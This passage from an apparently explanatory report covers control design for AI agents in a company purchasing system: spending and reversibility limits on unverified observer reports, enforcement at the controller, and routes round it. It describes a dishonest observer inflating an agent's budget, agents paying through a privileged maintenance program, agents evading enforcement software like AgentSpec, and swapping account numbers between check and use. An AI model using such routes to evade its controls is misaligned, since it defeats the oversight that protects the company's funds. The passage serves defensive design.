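When the controller can't check a report, it can limit the damage from believing it. For example, a good assessment might let the planning agent pay an existing supplier up to 500 euros, while a new account number or a larger amount would always need an employee's approval. In the example above, a false report from the observer would then not be enough to release the 4,000-euro deposit.

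*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), another draft, applies a related rule to delegation. An agent cannot pass on wider authority than it has in any of seven respects, including spending, reputation and reversibility. Reversibility is particularly useful for limiting what a report can lead to, because if the company can undo an action, it has time to discover that the report was false. One observer's opinion can therefore safely be the basis for a draft email, but usually not for a bank transfer.

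As with a stolen key, a limit on each payment is not enough without a limit on the total. The most that false reports can cost before someone stops them is:

greatest loss = min(limit per payment × number of false reports, total limit)

The controller has to apply the total limit across all observers and planning agents. If each of 20 planning agents had its own limit of 5,000 euros, an attacker who controlled an observer could release 100,000 euros. The controller also has to prevent any report from raising the limit. If it gave larger budgets to agents with better scores, a dishonest observer could first increase an agent's budget and then approve the payment.

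These limits fail when a single permitted action is too dangerous. For example, a spending limit does not stop a report from unlocking one reading of a customer database, and the company cannot take the data back once an agent has sent it outside. The limits also give employees more requests to approve, and an employee who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them carefully.

### Operations that bypass the controller

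Observers, evidence and limits work only if the request reaches the controller. A maintenance program that has the company's bank password can pay without any assessment, and so can an agent that gains control of that program, even if every observer is honest.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* separates authorisation, which evaluates a request against policy, from enforcement, which acts on the result. Without enforcement, authorisation only produces a record of decisions. For the purchasing system, enforcement means that only the controller has the credential the bank accepts, and that the network blocks every other route to the bank.

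High test scores don't show that all of an agent's actions go through the software that enforces its limits. *LATTICE* discusses AgentSpec, a language for writing such limits. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, but it comes with no formal guarantee that agents can't bypass it. A test that sends every action through the enforcement software measures how well the rules work, but doesn't cover actions that bypass the software.

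An attacker may also be able to change a request after the controller has approved it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. If the controller checks a transfer to the supplier and the payment program then rereads the account number from a shared file, someone could replace the number in between. *LATTICE* recommends isolating a copy of the data, so that the program acts on exactly what the controller checked. The agent's permissions and score can change too, so a payment approved at nine o'clock and sent at noon should go through a new check of both.

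Each cooperating organisation also needs controls inside its own systems. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* distinguishes permission to join the federation from an agent's permissions on its local machine. Admitting an agent does not guarantee that it will behave correctly afterwards, so the paper also relies on controls such as network isolation, tool restrictions, human approval and monitoring.

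Removing every privileged route is difficult because administrators may need one when the controller breaks down. The company could require two employees to open that route and have it close automatically after an hour. That would stop a single compromised agent from using the route unnoticed, but two employees who believed the same false report could still send the money.
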